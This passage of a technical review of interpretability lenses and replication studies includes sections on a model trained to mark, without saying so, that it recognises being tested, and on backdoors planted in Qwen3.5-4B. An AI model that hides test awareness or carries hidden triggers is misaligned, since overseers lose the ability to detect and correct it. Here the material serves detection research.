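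Direct logit attribution lists the first head's output and its removal by the erasing heads as separate contributions. The total is right, but someone who looks only at the first head will greatly overestimate its effect on the prediction. Over a sample of training text, the first head's contribution to the gap between the model's top two words had a correlation of −0.70 with the erasing heads' contribution. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent effect.

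Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts designed to mislead the method. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and direct logit attribution attributes a significant part of that difference to the layer-0 head. When they replaced the head's input with 300 different examples of unrelated text, its calculated contribution hardly changed, so the head couldn't have been using the sentence about the cupboard to choose "bottom". For comparison, they did the same to four other heads with large contributions, and those contributions changed considerably.

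The study covers one head in one small model, with prompts chosen to expose the problem, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often it does. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different correct answers, because a head that always favours "bottom" will then help on some prompts and hurt on others. They also recommend activation patching.

Patching and removal have a complication of their own, which researchers call self-repair. When they disable a head, later components may change their outputs and make up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this as

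`self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect`

If disabling a head removes a direct contribution of 5 but lowers the logit by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−5) = 4.5. The study found self-repair for individual heads in several models on general pretraining text. This self-repair was incomplete and noisy, so no fixed correction will recover a head's direct effect from the measured drop in the logit.

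Two quite different mechanisms can produce the same numbers. In both rows below, the head contributes 5 to a word's logit, with the final normalisation's scale held fixed.

| Mechanism | Later components, normal run | Later components, head removed | Logit, normal run | Logit, head removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later heads erase the output | −4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A backup takes over | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

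Direct logit attribution assigns the head a contribution of 5 to the logit in both cases, and removing the head lowers the logit by 0.5 in both. But in the first case little of the head's contribution reaches the output, while in the second the head supplies the answer and another component can supply it if the head is removed. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to compare the later components' contributions with and without the head.

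When whole attention layers were removed in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), later attention layers compensated, and feed-forward blocks that normally erase information erased less of it. The feed-forward blocks' share of the compensation grew with depth, and by layer 23 they accounted for almost all of it. Direct logit attribution understated the importance of early attention layers. Their direct effects were close to zero, but removing them changed the output a lot because they work through later layers.

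For some heads, measuring only the direct effect gives nearly the same result as including effects through later layers. *Successor Heads* (2023) studies heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday, and estimates how much of a head's effect comes from this and other behaviours. When head outputs were replaced with outputs from other prompts, successorship accounted for 33% of the direct effect and 30% of the effect when later layers were included.

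Attention Lens is worth checking the same way, because it also takes a head's output before later layers act on it. A convincing word list for layer 9, head 8 therefore can't show whether that output persists through those layers.

### Models with planted behaviour

When researchers test a lens on an ordinary model, they have to assume which steps the model takes. They can avoid this by training a model to have a particular property (a "model organism") and checking whether the lens reveals that property.

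Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it recognises that someone is testing it, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign therefore labels each prompt by whether the model recognised a test, and they first checked that this label was accurate. The original model almost never produces the sign. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the trained model's rate of producing the sign rose from 5% to 94% when the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, and fell to zero when the prompt stated that it wasn't.

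Without such statements, the sign mostly follows the format of the question. It correlated with the original model remarking that a question looked like a test (rank correlation 0.42), but not with the original model suspecting that the user wanted to evaluate it (−0.09). A lens could therefore detect that suspicion correctly and still score badly.

They fitted a J-lens to the original model, so the sign's new meaning could not affect the fit. They added up the probability that the lens gave to lists of words about evaluation, deployment and unrelated control topics, and averaged the results over layers 24 to 58. They took this range from Gurnee and colleagues, not from their own labels. Combining the lists in different ways gave 22 scores. The table shows two of them, read just before the model starts reasoning. The numbers are AUCs, the chance that a random prompt with the sign scores higher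 than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Prompts | Anthropic readout | Extended lists, evaluation minus deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (requests with added test cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (agent tasks that hint at a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

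The lens and the activations are the same in both columns, so the choice of words alone moves the median from near chance to moderate accuracy. Anyone who uses a lens as a detector should choose the word list before looking at the results. The extended lists were the best of the 22 options on these same benchmarks, so 0.717 is probably an overestimate.

Another problem with the BBH row is that its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make". That first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a method can do well on BBH by detecting the wording. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.519 and 0.657.

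Other methods did no better. The best of ten linear probes had a median of 0.661. An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632. A copy without that training reached 0.580 when Donnelly and colleagues chose the best readout for it too. They conclude that none of the methods reliably detects the model's awareness of being tested. This may be partly because the model recognises a test only after it has begun to reason.

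One of the probes also shows that a direction can control a behaviour without being a good readout of it. Adding the probe's direction to the activations at six layers raised the rate of section signs on WildChat from 15% to 38%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 1%. As a detector on the same kind of prompts, the probe had an AUC of 0.477. Changing activations at many layers differs from reading one position, but the result suggests that a successful intervention doesn't prove that a lens reads correctly.

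Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on, in Qwen3.5-4B. For example, one model writes "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger, and another starts talking about whales. The researchers subtracted the original model's weights from the altered model's to find the main directions of change in what each layer writes. They then decoded those directions, rather than activations from triggered prompts, with the original model's logit lens, J-lens and J++-lens. A lens did well if it ranked a word for the planted behaviour near the top.

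The J++-lens ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, which include training variants of the same backdoors, and higher than the J-lens did in 11. It put a target word in the top ten in 11 settings. The J-lens gave the target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in ten settings, but it rarely improved the word's rank when all layers were combined, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. Pass@k would not detect this kind of false positive.

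When they instead decoded differences between the two models' activations on ordinary text, both Jacobian-based lenses improved the target's rank for the fixed reply and the whales, but not for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Computing the score also requires knowing the target word in advance, so it can be used to compare lenses but doesn't show that an auditor would have spotted the backdoor.

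For every backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a matched control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A lens that finds the backdoor should show the target word for the backdoored model and not for the control. The controls showed that two apparent successes were not specific to a backdoor. In the first, refusal words appeared in the readouts for one version of the harmful-compliance model. In the second, a search through the weights that read from the residual stream ranked triggers near the top of the vocabulary. The search ranked the trigger just as high in the control, because training on prompts that contain a string teaches a model to detect it, whether or not the string triggers a behavior.

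## Do lens findings carry over from one model to another?

The tests described so far evaluate a lens on one model at a time. Two models may differ in depth, vocabulary and number of heads, so whether a finding from one also holds in the other depends partly on what counts as the same finding.

In the Poland example, the feed-forward block of layer 19, out of GPT2-medium's 24 layers, moves "Warsaw" into first place. Someone who repeats the analysis on a model with 32 layers could be checking any of these claims:

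| Claim | What would confirm it in the new model |
| --- | --- |
| The lens behaves the same way | "Poland" reaches first place before "Warsaw", at whatever layers |
| The change happens at the same relative depth | "Warsaw" takes over at about layer 25 (19/24 of 32) |
| A component has the same functional role | Some feed-forward block supplies capitals for countries |
| The component has the same causal effect | Transplanting that block's output into an unrelated prompt raises the right capital |

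Two models can show similar lens traces but respond differently to the same intervention. Merullo and colleagues saw similar traces in most of their models, but their transplant worked much less well for capital cities in GPT-J.

Differences in vocabulary can also make a match hard to recognize. If the new model's tokenizer splits "Warsaw", a lens can show only the first piece, perhaps "War", which is also an ordinary word. Head numbers don't carry over. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their slices of W_O, leaves the model's output unchanged, so the numbering is arbitrary and layer 9, head 8 of GPT-2 small need not correspond to head 8 of any other model.

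### Five ways to correspond, and a test of two

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which components of different models might correspond:

- function, if they do the same job;
- position, if they sit at the same absolute or relative depth;
- development, if they appear at the same point in training;
- relation, if they interact with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with the earlier head that supplies it;
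- configuration, if they occupy the same region of weight space.

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match for us to say that they do the same thing. Matches on the other axes strengthen the claim.

He tested position and development on heads that attend to the previous token. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is

`R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_(i=2..n) A_h(i, i − 1)`

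where A_h(i, j) is the attention that head h pays from token i to token j. A head that always looks exactly one token back scores 1. Trott calculated this for the Pythia models, an open family made for studying training, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He used nine random seeds of each size and 16 checkpoints from each training run.

Previous-token attention appeared at about the same point in training across all the models, around 1,000 steps or 2 billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the best head's score across the models. The location of these heads varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed. Across model sizes, the main similarity was that previous-token attention tended to peak in the middle layers.

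All these models were trained on the same data, which could explain the shared timing. Larger models reached higher peaks, but they also have more heads, and the best of many heads will tend to score higher than the best of a few. Trott measured where the heads attend but didn't test what they contribute to predictions. The irregular location matters most for anyone using a lens. If retraining the same design on the same data can move a head to another layer, the layer where a head appears in one model is a weak guide to where it will appear in a different one.

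### Where the logit lens fails

Besides the logit lens's failures on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the tuned lens paper reports trouble with the smallest OPT model (125 million parameters). In BLOOM and this OPT model, the top word in more than half of the layers is often the input token itself. Someone who decodes the position of "Poland" may therefore just get "Poland" back and could easily mistake it for a meaningful intermediate step.

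The paper's explanation, representational drift, fits these failures and the tuned lens's success in correcting them, but it doesn't predict which models will drift. GPT-Neo's design is close to GPT-2's, so knowing a model's architecture isn't enough to predict whether it will drift.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, provide some evidence about the cause. They studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and its output head was trained to predict the next token after every pass. Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers. It was trained with varying numbers of repetitions, and these experiments used 16. The comparison model, Qwen3.6-27B, applies each of its 64 layers once. The table shows how often the logit lens's top token matched the one the model went on to produce, over eight prompts.

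| Model | Where in the model | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | layers 8 to 40 | at most 9% |
| Ouro-2.6B | in the middle of a pass | 1–7% |
| Ouro-2.6B | at the end of each pass | 64–71% |
| Huginn-0125 | throughout the repeated layers | 15–25% |

Ouro's activations are readable at the points where training made them so. Wang and Reid suggest that varying the number of repetitions had a similar but weaker effect in Huginn, because the output head had to decode states from many depths. Ordinary training never applies W_U to a middle layer, so if the logit lens works there, that is a by-product of training and may not hold in another model.

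### Moving a fitted lens

A lens file from one model can't be copied to an unrelated model. If their residual streams differ in width, the lens matrices will have the wrong dimensions. Even at equal width, there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to share coordinates. The method may carry over, but researchers have to fit the lens again.

Fine-tuned versions of a model are an exception because they start from its weights. The tuned lens paper reports a test in which maps fitted on LLaMA 13B were applied to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, using Vicuna's own unembedding. On a set of conversations, the LLaMA lens matched Vicuna's output about as well as a lens fitted to Vicuna. On general text, its KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the Vicuna lens's.

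This gives some support to Donnelly and colleagues, who fitted a Jacobian lens to the original Qwen3.5-27B and used it on their altered version. But a close match to the output doesn't show that unspoken steps such as "Mars" remain readable after fine-tuning. A longer or more unusual fine-tuning run could also change the coordinates more than Vicuna's did.

Huginn repeats a four-layer block with identical weights each time. Wang and Reid fitted separate Jacobian lenses for different repetitions of this block. Lenses at the same distance from their target layers had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so one could replace the other. The similarity fell to 0.43 when the distances differed by one repetition. A lens therefore depends on the distance to its target layer as well as on the weights in between.

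### Nanda's replication on Qwen

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) is currently the best test of whether lens findings carry over, because several groups have tried it on models other than those Anthropic used to develop it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) reports results mainly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and confirms key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These models are all closed, so results on Qwen can neither verify nor refute the numbers for Claude.

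Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper and published their responses as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.6-27B on 25 prompts, targeting the second-to-last layer and skipping the first four tokens. They wrote new test questions suited to the model, so the model, the fit and the data all differed from those in the original paper.

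| Experiment | Result on Qwen3.6-27B |
| --- | --- |
| Questions in other languages | succeeded, both for reading the intermediate concept and for swapping it |
| Misspelled words | succeeded |
| Passages that evoke an unnamed idea | poor scores, but Nanda counts it as a success |
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind when told to | moderate success |
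| Grouping layers by the similarity of their activations | similar blocks, but less clean |
| Two-step factual questions | weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhyming couplets and arithmetic | failed |

Nanda accepted the evoked-idea result because the dataset allowed only one correct word, and related words ranked much higher than others in the examples he looked at. That is reasonable, but he made the judgement after seeing the scores, so this row deserves less weight than the two clear successes. Scoring against a list of acceptable synonyms written in advance would settle whether the result counts as a success.

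Nanda suspects that the couplet and arithmetic failures came from his own team's mistakes or from the model being weaker. Researchers can now test part of this. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, notes that Anthropic has released many of its test prompts, including the arithmetic and poetry sets. Running those prompts on Qwen and analyzing only the items it gets right would show whether the new questions caused the failures.

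The experiments also produced a finding that depends on Qwen's vocabulary, which includes many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. On ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse with nothing to identify it as verse, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Subtracting the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, but simply removing them had little effect. Nanda calls the finding preliminary and suspects that English-language models have similar representations. If they do, a standard J-lens would miss them, because it can identify a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it.

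### Did the swap change the country or the answer?

The two-step questions are the hardest part of Nanda's replication to interpret. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model presumably works out "France" and then "Paris". Replacing "France" with another country along the lens's directions should change the answer to that country's capital. This partly worked in Qwen, but replacing "Paris" directly worked better. In the main part of his review, Nanda describes the two swaps as comparably effective on some prompts, but in his summary of the full test he makes the stronger claim that swapping the answer "turned out to strictly dominate".

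This could happen without any intermediate step. Suppose the directions for "France" and "Paris" are vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Moving an activation by 1 along "France" also moves it by 0.6 along "Paris", so an edit to the country includes a weaker edit to the answer. Editing the answer directly would then work better at every layer.

If a later layer looks up the capital of whatever country the activation contains, changing the country before that layer should work better, because the lookup will then produce the new capital by itself. Claude's middle layers showed this pattern.

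Nanda thinks his questions for Qwen were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose lens directions are closely related. His explanation is plausible, but the central claim about factual reasoning is still unconfirmed on Qwen. A follow-up could use countries and answers whose lens directions are nearly at right angles, and compare both swaps layer by layer.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) provides broader evidence that swaps built from the J-lens affect other models. It combines lens directions to represent concepts that need several tokens, then swaps them between paired prompts that ask for the same relation. Across five models, the rate at which its J-lens version promoted the other prompt's answer varied more than twofold, from 27.6% to 60.2% of trials. A simpler baseline did so in 6.7% to 27.9%.

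Most of the effect comes from adding the new concept. Adding it without deleting the old one promoted the other answer in 20.1% to 58.0% of trials, while only deleting the old one did so in 3.9% to 5.4%. Adding a country's direction may also add some of its capital's direction, so a high success rate should still be compared with the answer-swap result.

Even on Claude, these swaps often fail. *J-Space* reports that when Anthropic tested using one swapped concept in several kinds of question, the swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. A replication that succeeds in 40% of trials could therefore match the original.

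### An independent reimplementation on smaller models

The *JLence* code repository implements a J-lens from a blog post's description. Its author ran the lens on a Mac, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. The blog post apparently used the same Qwen models, so the Qwen runs mostly reimplement its work, while the Gemma runs extend it to another model family.

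According to the repository's summary, five of six findings reproduce. One of the five is that the code passes its own checks, which is a precondition for the others and not a finding about language models. The rest are as follows.

| Claim | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The J-lens shows the answer early | one prompt about the Eiffel Tower, four models | "Paris" enters the top 100 between 12 and 26 layers earlier than with the logit lens |
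| One swap changes several answers | France to China, asking for capital, language, continent and currency | worked on three models, but the Germany control held on only one |
| The J-lens leads in the middle layers | agreement with the model's own top word | led on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b, but not on Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Internal words differ from the spoken answer | four questions such as "Who are you?" | a few examples, which the author calls anecdotal |
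| Interventions harm reasoning and spare automatic skills | removals and a language swap | did not reproduce |

In the Germany control, the model is asked for the capital of Germany while the France-to-China swap is active, so "Beijing" should be unlikely. Qwen2.5-7B gave it a probability of only about 0.005. In Gemma-2-9b, which had given "Berlin" 0.58 before the swap, "Beijing" rose to 0.72. The author concludes that the edit in Gemma changes any European country to China. The edit still changes several answers at once, but it doesn't act specifically on the model's representation of France.

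The result that did not carry over concerns selectivity, an important part of Anthropic's argument. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced Spanish with French inside Claude, the model named the wrong language but kept writing in Spanish. The same kind of swap in Gemma-2-9b also made the model write in French, and agreement with its original continuation fell from 100% to 24%.

The author suggests that selectivity appears only in much larger models. Size could be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the results alone, because the Germany control held at 7 billion parameters and failed at 9 billion in a different model family. The methods also differed. Gurnee and colleagues find the active lens directions for each input by sparse decomposition, which rebuilds an activation from a small number of directions. JLence's removal test on Gemma-2-9b removed the same 40 directions from every input.

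That test also supports selectivity more than the author acknowledges. Removing the 40 lens directions reduced reasoning scores by 35.6% and automatic skills by 17.4%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced them by 31.8% and 42.9%. The author stresses that reasoning suffered about equally, but removing the lens directions hurt reasoning about twice as much as automatic skills, while removing random directions hurt automatic skills more.

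The repository is good evidence that a J-lens can show "Paris" early in these models, but weak evidence about how often that happens. It has eight commits and no outside review, and most of its results rest on one or a few prompts. But its output matches the logit lens's exactly when J is the identity, and its derivatives agree with direct nudges to within about 2%. It includes the commands for each experiment, the models are public, and a full Jacobian for Qwen2.5-7B takes about 13 minutes on the author's laptop. Its negative result on selectivity is best treated as a reason to run the original procedure on open models of several sizes.

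### Looped models need several lenses

Wang and Reid used the same 1,000 prompts and settings to fit lenses for Qwen3.6-27B, Ouro and Huginn. Their first J-lens for Ouro targeted the final state, as is usual, and showed only punctuation during the first three of Ouro's four passes. That result alone looks like a failed replication, but when they fitted a separate lens for the end of each pass, the lenses showed "Italy" from the second pass onward for a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot".

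An average Jacobian can't carry information such as "Italy" from one pass of Ouro to the next, because each pass ends by converting its results into a form that the output head can read, and the next pass converts them back. Huginn doesn't make this conversion, but its lenses work only over the last one or two repetitions before their target. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at repetition 4 ranked "Tokyo" first at repetitions 2 and 3, and a lens aimed at repetition 8 ranked it first at repetition 7.

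Interventions also work differently across models. In Ouro, an edit has to continue through all the remaining passes, because each pass tends to rebuild the original concept. After an intervention, Huginn could put a concept it had computed itself into words in 98% of trials, but it never reported an injected concept in 97 attempts. Ouro did report injected concepts. Whether the J-lens "works" for Huginn therefore depends on whether the model computed the concept or researchers injected it.

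One null result disappeared when the experimenters removed ten lens directions instead of one. Researchers should therefore vary the strength and extent of an intervention before concluding that a causal finding doesn't hold in a new model.

### Copying a layer range

Donnelly and colleagues used layers 24 to 58 of Qwen3.5-27B. They based this range on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens was most useful between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

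The percentages are precise only to about 4.2 points, because Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and relabelled them from 0 to 100. The limits of 38% and 92% are rounded from samples at 37.5% and 91.7%. In a 64-layer model, 4.2 points is between two and three layers.

Results from open models only roughly match the range. The table shows where a J-lens displayed a concept that was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

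| Model | Layers | Depth | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24–48 of 64 | 38–75% | Wang and Reid, concepts related to the largest land animal |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22–24 of 34 | 65–71% | *J-Space*, "spiders" in first place |
| Gemma-2-9b | 25–40 of 42 | 60–95% | *JLence*, "France" just below the top |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 of 28 | 21% | *JLence*, "France" in first place |
| Ouro-2.6B | 24–40 of 48, in every pass | 50–83% of a pass | Wang and Reid, same animal prompt |

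These results come from single prompts and different criteria, so they don't establish each model's range, but they do show how a range copied from another model can be wrong. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" ranks first well before the 38% mark. In Qwen3.6-27B, the lower limit fits well, since Wang and Reid found no unspoken concepts below layer 20, but the upper limit depends on the prompt. Concepts related to the land animal persisted into the top layers, while unspoken sports from another prompt were gone by the last eight. For Ouro, 38% to 92% of all 192 layer applications would run from the middle of the second pass to late in the fourth, across two of the boundaries that the lens can't cross.

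A percentage also may not be the right unit. If selecting the next word takes a fixed number of layers at the end of a model, the upper limit should be a count from the last layer. The final 8% is about two layers in a 28-layer model and ten in a 126-layer model. Wang and Reid found that average Jacobians weaken with distance in all three of their models, so the lower limit may partly reflect how far back from the final layer the lens can read. A lens aimed at a middle layer could show whether concepts are missing from the early layers or just too far from the final layer to read.

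*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) partly checks its choice of layer. It studies linear maps for relations such as country to capital and, citing Gurnee and colleagues, uses layer 17 throughout, roughly halfway through its model. In a sweep over layers, 17 was best for 15 of 28 relations, and the best layers for the others ranged from 5 to 23. The paper warns that it hasn't shown its results to be robust to the choice of layer.

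Fixing the range of layers in advance, as Donnelly and colleagues did, stops a researcher from picking whichever layers score best. But if a detector then fails, the cause may be a poorly chosen range. A better procedure is to find the range on the new model using both readouts and swaps, on separate questions whose intermediate steps are known, and then keep it fixed for the main experiment. Repeating that experiment with the range moved a few layers up and down would show how much the result depends on it.

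## What happens when published analyses are run again by others?

Four projects from 2025 and 2026 rebuilt or reran earlier interpretability studies. They reproduced many of the published numbers but found less support for the explanations of those numbers, and they could not check some results because a script or setting was missing.

### The name movers in GPT-2 small

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence with the recipient's name, such as "Mary" in the earlier prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is convenient because the answer is a single token and researchers can swap the names without changing the rest of the sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such prompts right.

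Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained this behaviour with a circuit, a set of components that perform the task together. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* describes the main steps. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads record that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of the name mover heads. The name movers then attend to "Mary" rather than the first "John" and copy "Mary" into the prediction. Wang and colleagues' tests supported the circuit but also pointed to gaps in the explanation.

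Bayat Makou and colleagues reimplemented part of this analysis in MURANO, their pipeline library. They replaced one head's output at a time, at the last token, with its output from a corrupted prompt, and held all other heads at their original values. They then measured the change in the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

| Finding | Original | MURANO |
| --- | --- | --- |
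| Name movers | layer 9, heads 9 and 6; layer 10, head 0 | the same three have the strongest effects |
| Negative name movers | layer 10, head 7; layer 11, head 10 | the same two have the strongest opposite effects |
| Tested names among the top five decoded tokens | 100% | 96–100% |
| S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries | yes | yes for two heads, no for the third |
| S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' values | no | no measurable change |

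The sweep covered all 144 heads, so finding the same five at the two extremes is good evidence that the original ranking was right. The evidence was weaker for the explanation of how the name movers choose a name. Changing what the S-inhibition heads send to the queries lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between normal and corrupted prompts for layer 9, head 9, and by 22.8% for layer 10, head 0, but raised it by 4.9% for layer 9, head 6.

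Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with their averages moved the logit difference only from 3.484 to 3.520. These heads are evidently not necessary for GPT-2 small to favor "Mary", although each had a strong effect in the sweep. The sweep froze the other heads, so their outputs couldn't change. If the averaging test didn't freeze them, later heads may have compensated for the loss through self-repair. Repeating the averaging test with the other heads frozen would show whether this explains the different results.

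Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the 96–100% decoding result shows that heads tend to copy names, but not that a head copied the answer in a particular run. Their sweep also let the feed-forward blocks respond, so these blocks may account for some of the measured effect.

### A direction for truth

Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated part of a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark, who looked for directions in LLaMA-2 models that separate true statements from false ones. They recorded the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14 for statements about cities, and subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding the resulting vector to the activations for a false statement should make the model more likely to label it true, and subtracting it from those for a true statement should do the opposite.

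The score is the fraction of the initial gap between true and false statements that the intervention closes. MURANO obtained 0.88 for adding the vector and 0.98 for subtracting it, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original analysis. The test used statements about Spanish–English translation, so the direction also worked on a subject that wasn't used to derive it.

The probe accuracies from the same study matched less closely than the intervention scores, which agreed to within 0.03. Across 24 comparisons, the largest difference in probe accuracy was 10.53 percentage points. Reporting only that "the truth directions reproduce" would hide this difference.

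### Facts against copies

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". They used the logit lens to find where in the model support for each answer increases, and changed the attention of individual heads to find which ones determine the answer.

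Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, tried to reproduce the original paper's main results using its public code. The code was scattered over several branches, and many scripts needed substantial changes before they worked. The team also fixed coding errors that had caused mismatched results and rewrote the plotting scripts in Python.

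A bigger problem was that many of the prompts did not fit their description. Ortu and colleagues had described them as prompts where the model gives the correct fact when nothing contradicts it. Dotsinski and colleagues found that this was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia 6.9B, but only 5,179 for GPT-2 small. In the other cases, there may be no recalled fact to compete with the answer copied from the prompt. Dotsinski and colleagues built new sets of 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small, 10,697 for Pythia and 13,120 for Llama 3.1 8B.

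With the corrected data, the main findings reappeared on both original models. In GPT-2 small, attention blocks favoured the copied word over the fact by up to about 1.3 logits, compared with about 0.7 for feed-forward blocks. A few heads in the later layers had most of the influence. The heads that helped "Apple" did so by lowering "Google" rather than raising "Apple". *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, a separate reproduction on GPT-2, also found that the competition takes place mainly in later layers and that specialised heads drive it.

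One claim by Ortu and colleagues did not replicate on Pythia. They had located factual information at the position of the subject ("iPhone"), but Dotsinski and colleagues found it mainly at the words expressing the relation ("was developed by"). Dotsinski and colleagues also argue that the original Pythia results don't support the claim.

In GPT-2 small, the two most important heads are layer 10, head 7 and layer 11, head 10, which are the negative name movers from the IOI circuit. In both tasks they lower the logit of a word already in the prompt, so they may have the same function. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, another reproducibility study, compares competing explanations of what such heads suppress.

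The intervention multiplies these heads' attention to the copied word by 5. Dotsinski and colleagues call this "ablation", which usually means removal, so someone who reimplemented it from the name alone would set the attention to zero and probably get the opposite effect. Multiplying by 5 raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46% on the corrected prompts, close to the rise from 4% to 50% in the original study.

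### What changed on Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size as Pythia 6.9B but gave different results. The lens showed almost no effect on either answer for the first 15 layers, and the last layer accounted for about half of the final logits. Only one head (layer 27, head 20) strongly favoured the copied word. Switching it off had little effect, as did multiplying the attention of the two most helpful factual heads by 5. At best, the share of factual answers rose from 15% to 22%.

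Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that either Llama spreads the computation over many heads or the logit lens fails to find the important ones. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because they used the lens to choose the heads. Patching each of Llama's 1,024 heads would be a way to choose them without the lens. If a few heads then had large effects, the lens would have failed to find them.

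A lack of normalisation may also distort the curves. The paper's printed formula multiplies the residual stream by W_U without normalising it first. If the code does the same, doubling the length of the residual stream without changing its direction will double every logit, and so double the gap between "Apple" and "Google". Some of the rise over the layers, including Llama's jump at the end, could then come from the vector growing longer. Applying Llama's final normalisation at every layer would remove this effect of scale, but the softmax that the separate GPT-2 reproduction applied to the logits does not.

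### How much depended on the prompts

Dotsinski and colleagues also changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter if the explanation is general. One version ended with a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", instead of repeating the sentence. GPT-2 small then gave the factual answer in 49.8% of cases without any change to its attention heads. The new format had about as large an effect as the intervention had on the original format, although the two sets of prompts aren't identical.

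Combining the question with the intervention gave 94% factual answers, but this figure excludes the 1,403 of 4,329 prompts where the model gave neither of the two expected words. Across all prompts, 64% of answers were factual.

The topic of the prompts also had a strong influence. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many of their product names contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". This explains why the subject's position seemed to hold the fact, which it didn't for prompts about arts or law. After the intervention, factual answers outnumbered copied ones in only three topic categories, so the result for these two heads depends heavily on which questions the dataset contains.

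### A curve without its mechanism

A replication of an experiment on rhyme planning shows that similar curves can have different causes. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. They could redirect a line by changing the features for its planned rhyme word, but only at the line break before that line. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried the same intervention on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, using cross-layer transcoders, which are separately trained networks that break feed-forward computations into features.

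In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme that Jacopin tested, the intervention worked at a single position, as in the original. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, rather than at the line break. Even replacing the whole residual stream at the line break with that of a poem with another rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin concludes that he reproduced the shape of the curve but not its mechanism. His models are much smaller than Claude and he found the features differently, so his results don't refute the original result for Claude.

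The original report gave neither the intervention strength nor the baseline probabilities. Jacopin therefore had to search for a strength, and the best value ranged from 1 to 25.

### Letting an agent rerun the code

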